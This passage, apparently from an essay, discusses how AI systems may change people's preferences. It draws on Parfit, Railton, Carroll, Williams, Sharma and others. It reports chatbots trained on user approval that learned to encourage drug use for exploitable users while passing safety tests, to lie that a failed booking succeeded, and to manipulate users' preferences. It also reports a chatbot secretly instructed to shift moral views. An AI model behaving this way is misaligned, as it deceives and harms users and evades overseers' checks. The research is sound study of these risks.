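Serving a person's initial preferences seems to remove the AI's incentive to change them, since changing them would not raise its score. This works with ordinary Bob. But if the AI first meets him when he is a believer, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will convert him again. Asking him for his current preferences from time to time might not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he would ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might likewise encourage the unhealthy habits of thought that he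 came in with.

This objective can even lead the AI to change the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but he will never try on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he was a poet he would hate it and score every further step at −10. To serve his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one for as long as it can.

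The example is adapted from a milder one in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit recalls that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire, although he thought no less of poetry. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems because he had wanted to for so many years. An AI that gives a person's initial preferences complete authority would have to accept a very similar claim.

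Parfit also saw that if people can ignore a desire because they no longer have it, it is hard to explain why they must give full weight to one they don't have yet.

The best reason to use final preferences is that people often understand something better after experiencing it. But an AI judged by those preferences has an incentive to change them. Even if there is only one step, this objective favours showing Bob a conspiracy theory, because afterwards he would score this at 100, whereas he would score being left alone at only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can raise its score by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

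Suppose a woman expects to grow wiser and predicts that she will one day give up an ideal. Parfit points out that if she thinks her later view will be better justified, she has in effect changed her mind already. If she doesn't think so, she has no reason to defer to that view merely because it will come later. So an AI should presumably give extra weight to someone's final preferences only if she will have understood more by then.

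The argument for momentary approval is that the person at each step is the one who has to live through it. This objective serves Derek well by leaving him alone, but it converts Bob. Having the AI optimize only for the next step would prevent Bob's conversion, but it would also ignore delayed harms. In another of the paper's examples, readers enjoy a piece of clickbait when they first see it, then lose trust in the recommendations and enjoy everything less. A short-sighted system shows them the clickbait, while a more far-sighted one mostly doesn't. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods. A longer horizon gives an AI more reason to avoid influence that does harm later, but also more opportunity to benefit from influence that takes time to work.

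An AI that uses the evaluations a person would have had without it protects Bob, who would have stayed as he was. It still fails Derek, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition, and by that standard he should be writing poems. It also recommends clickbait, because it scores clickbait as readers who had never been disillusioned would. If the AI must also not alter how a person's evaluations develop, it avoids all these mistakes, but in most of the paper's examples it then does nothing. That would be bad in a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people.

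The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, allows influence if everyone concerned would approve. It requires that

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(do nothing) for every reachable θ.

If several policies meet this condition, the AI picks one that cannot be improved on one evaluation without getting worse on another. Alice would then be no worse off than without the AI, as judged by either her earlier or later self. This is the most attractive of the eight as a safeguard. But it rules out nudging Diana, because she would object while tired. It also gives a veto to the person in every cognitive state the AI could produce, including states only a manipulative AI would produce, so Bob as a believer could block a policy even if nobody ever made him a believer. It is also not always clear what doing nothing would mean for a system such as a news feed, which has to show people something.

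Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for such cases, though they are cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose preferences change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

### Training on approval

These examples show what an AI would do if it maximised each objective perfectly. Whether real training methods have similar effects is an empirical question. Researchers first studied it in the recommender systems that choose posts and videos. These systems learn from clicks and other signs of engagement at each step, so they roughly maximise momentary approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies found these systems can have an incentive to influence their users, and investigates whether the same is true of chatbots.

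Researchers repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more of the answers that users gave a thumbs up and fewer of those they gave a thumbs down. Other language models played the users. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time, but within a few rounds it had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, as long as those users rewarded it. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

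In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This is close to Bob's case, because the chatbot changed what users did, and that made them more approving later. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup was unrealistic, since they had stipulated that the users would be pleased.

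They also tested what happens when just 2 per cent of users reward the chatbot for bad behaviour. It learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing wrong with the chatbot.

In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing this, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. As an attempted fix, another model removed from the training data the conversations it judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying but began to put people off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Instead of giving users a false belief about their booking, it now got approval by weakening their preference for having one.

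The experiments involved no real people, and most of the training optimized for only one or two steps ahead. They are therefore good evidence that training on approval *can* produce harmful influence, but not of how often it does.

### Effects on real users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't authentically the user's, and actions that don't fit the user's values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for harm, such as Claude confirming a delusion or a user handing all moral judgments over to it.

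The most common of the three severe forms was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that they had acted against their values. Some of them regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. The researchers found no clear cases of Claude distorting a user's value judgments, but they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might see nothing to complain about.

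User ratings suggest why approval is a poor guide. In a separate sample, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also rated conversations more highly than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their values, but this difference is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such actions.

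Developers often use human feedback to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the chatbot on that model's scores. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Picking its highest-scoring answer from as many as 32 barely changed how often answers were harmful. This is more reassuring than the result with the simulated users, but it suggests that ordinary training does little to remove the problem.

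Experiments can test more directly whether AI changes people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up.

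| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one. The changes were still there when the study ended two weeks later, but they might have happened without the chatbot's influence. It always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because the ratings in that group started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. It is also unclear whether anyone's basic values changed. A participant who became more lenient toward the manager might care about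 fairness as much as before but have thought of an innocent explanation for the promotion. Views about how severely to punish people changed much less consistently.

Chatbots may also influence values without being instructed to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 adults wrote advice for people facing dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written answer. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities toward values with a personal focus. Since both groups got an AI's opinion, the difference seems to come from the conversation itself.

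AI can also change how much people want to use AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The support was better only for people who had chosen it, but preferences also shifted among those who hadn't. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over repeated sessions people rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it, whether or not it was personalised. They may simply have learned what it was good for. But a developer who treats rising approval as proof that a product is serving people better could be mistaken, because some of the rise may come from changes in the people.

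### What a person would want if she knew more

If neither earlier nor later preferences automatically take priority, perhaps the AI should serve the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a well-known account of this kind. In one of his examples, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for him.

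In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on these wishes only where they converged. Carroll and colleagues treat this as what the table calls a privileged reward. They doubt that anyone could reach the ideal cognitive state or reliably work out what a person in that state would want.

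The idea works very well for derived preferences. Lonnie wants to feel better, and the AI can serve that wish by using true beliefs in place of his false ones. The order in which he learns things also doesn't matter. If he conditionalises on E and then on F, his credence in any claim X ends up as p(X | E and F), just as it would if he learned F first. Since his utilities are also the same in either order, so are his preferences.

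This isn't guaranteed if learning can change what someone cares about. Suppose a woman is choosing between a solitary life and a family life, and gives solitude a weight of 0.5 out of 1. Reading a hermit's memoir would move that weight halfway from its current value to 1, and reading the memoir of a mother of six would move it halfway to 0.

| | After the first book | After the second book | She prefers |
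|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit, then mother | 0.75 | 0.375 | Family life |
| Mother, then hermit | 0.25 | 0.625 | Solitude |

She has read the same two books in either case. Rereading them doesn't help, because if she keeps alternating, her weight ends up swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. So there is no single answer to what she would want if she had read both.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised objections of this kind to full-information accounts. Sobel argued that to compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and that some experiences interfere with others. Someone who has lived in a big city can't find out what it is like to belong to a closed religious community and know of no alternative. Even if she forgot each life before trying the next, she would have to compare them all at the end, and her reactions might depend on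 the order she had lived them in. Rosati added that a person who could take in so much information might differ so much from the actual person that it is unclear why her preferences should count.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, argues that the problem is more general. There are many reasonable ways to idealise a person, differing in what she learns, in what order, and how much her character is allowed to change. They could lead to quite different values. If values depend on people's attitudes, there may be no fact about which way is right, and at some point she may just have to decide.

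A natural reply is to show the woman both rows of the table. Once she knows that she would side with whichever book she read last, she might distrust both reactions and look for a reason that doesn't depend on the reading order. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders. An AI that could simulate her accurately could try many more of these than she could, and she could ask what the results have in common.

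This helps only partly, because her reaction to the comparison might depend on how the AI presents it. She would need to see several presentations, and then her reactions to those. Many people probably have no settled preferences about how to resolve such conflicts. If so, the AI would partly be creating the answer it was trying to find, as the interviewers may have done with the question about communist reporters.

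A more modest use of the idea seems better. If the woman would want to stay close to her sister whatever she read and in whatever order, the AI has good reason to help with that. If different orders would lead her to want different things, the AI can tell her so and let her choose. This resembles Yudkowsky's condition that people's wishes converge, and it has the same drawback as requiring every self to approve: the more the results differ, the less the AI can do.

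### Legitimate changes of value

Bob and Diana have identical scores, so the scores can't explain why it is acceptable to nudge Diana. The explanation may lie in how the change comes about. Nora Ammann argues that AI alignment needs an account of which value changes are legitimate, and she connects legitimacy with how far a person determines the change herself.

The ability to stop or reverse the change would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if we fill in the details in the obvious way. Suppose Diana signed up for the trainer, knows what it is trying to do, and can turn it off whether she is tired or energised. She then has plenty of chances to stop or reverse the process. If Bob comes to distrust anyone who disagrees with the conspiracy theories, he loses the ability to correct himself as he goes along. If Diana had never asked for the trainer and couldn't silence it, nudging her would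 look much worse, although her scores would be the same.

Self-determination comes in degrees, however, and it isn't always necessary for a change in values to be legitimate. Parents and teachers shape children's values long before the children can agree to it, and much of this is plainly legitimate. Self-determination also doesn't seem to be sufficient, since a man might freely choose, step by step, to spend all his time with a chatbot that agrees with him.

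Requiring the person's approval has problems too. If she has to approve beforehand, an unexpected experience can't legitimately improve her views, as befriending his neighbor did for the man with racist preferences. If approval afterwards is enough, converting Bob was fine. Requiring both would rule out the clearest abuses, but it would also prevent the AI from helping someone whose earlier values were the problem.

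Parfit distinguishes several ways of losing a desire. Someone may decide that what she wanted was not worth wanting, and can then reasonably ignore the old desire. Her interest may simply move to something else, as Parfit's did from poetry. Or she may see the change as a corruption, which gives her reason to give more weight to what she used to value. An AI could treat these cases differently, but it would need to know which case it faced. The person's own account may not settle this, because someone whose values have been corrupted may sincerely say that she has seen through her old ideals.

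Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them even if its advice is well intended. By their study's standard, a chatbot would do worse by telling a user that her partner is toxic and she should leave than by helping her work out what she wants from a relationship. This is a sensible default, although a user in danger may need a direct answer.

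Letting people state preferences about the changes themselves could reduce some of the difficulty. The reward functions in the model score only the AI's actions and their results in the world, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending them to score changes from one cognitive state to another. Alice could then tell her assistant that she welcomes new medical evidence but doesn't want it to reassure her just to keep her happy. If she later asked for fast food, the assistant would order it if a new test result had prompted the request, but would remind her of what she had said if its own soothing had.

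Such instructions work like a plan that covers changes of mind as well as changes in circumstances, but Alice can't foresee everything that might change her. The assistant could also influence the instructions themselves. To protect her from such manipulation, it would have to judge any change to her instructions by the old ones, but this could hold her to rules she had good reason to give up. A waiting period, or a conversation with someone other than the assistant, might let her revise them without giving the assistant control over the result.
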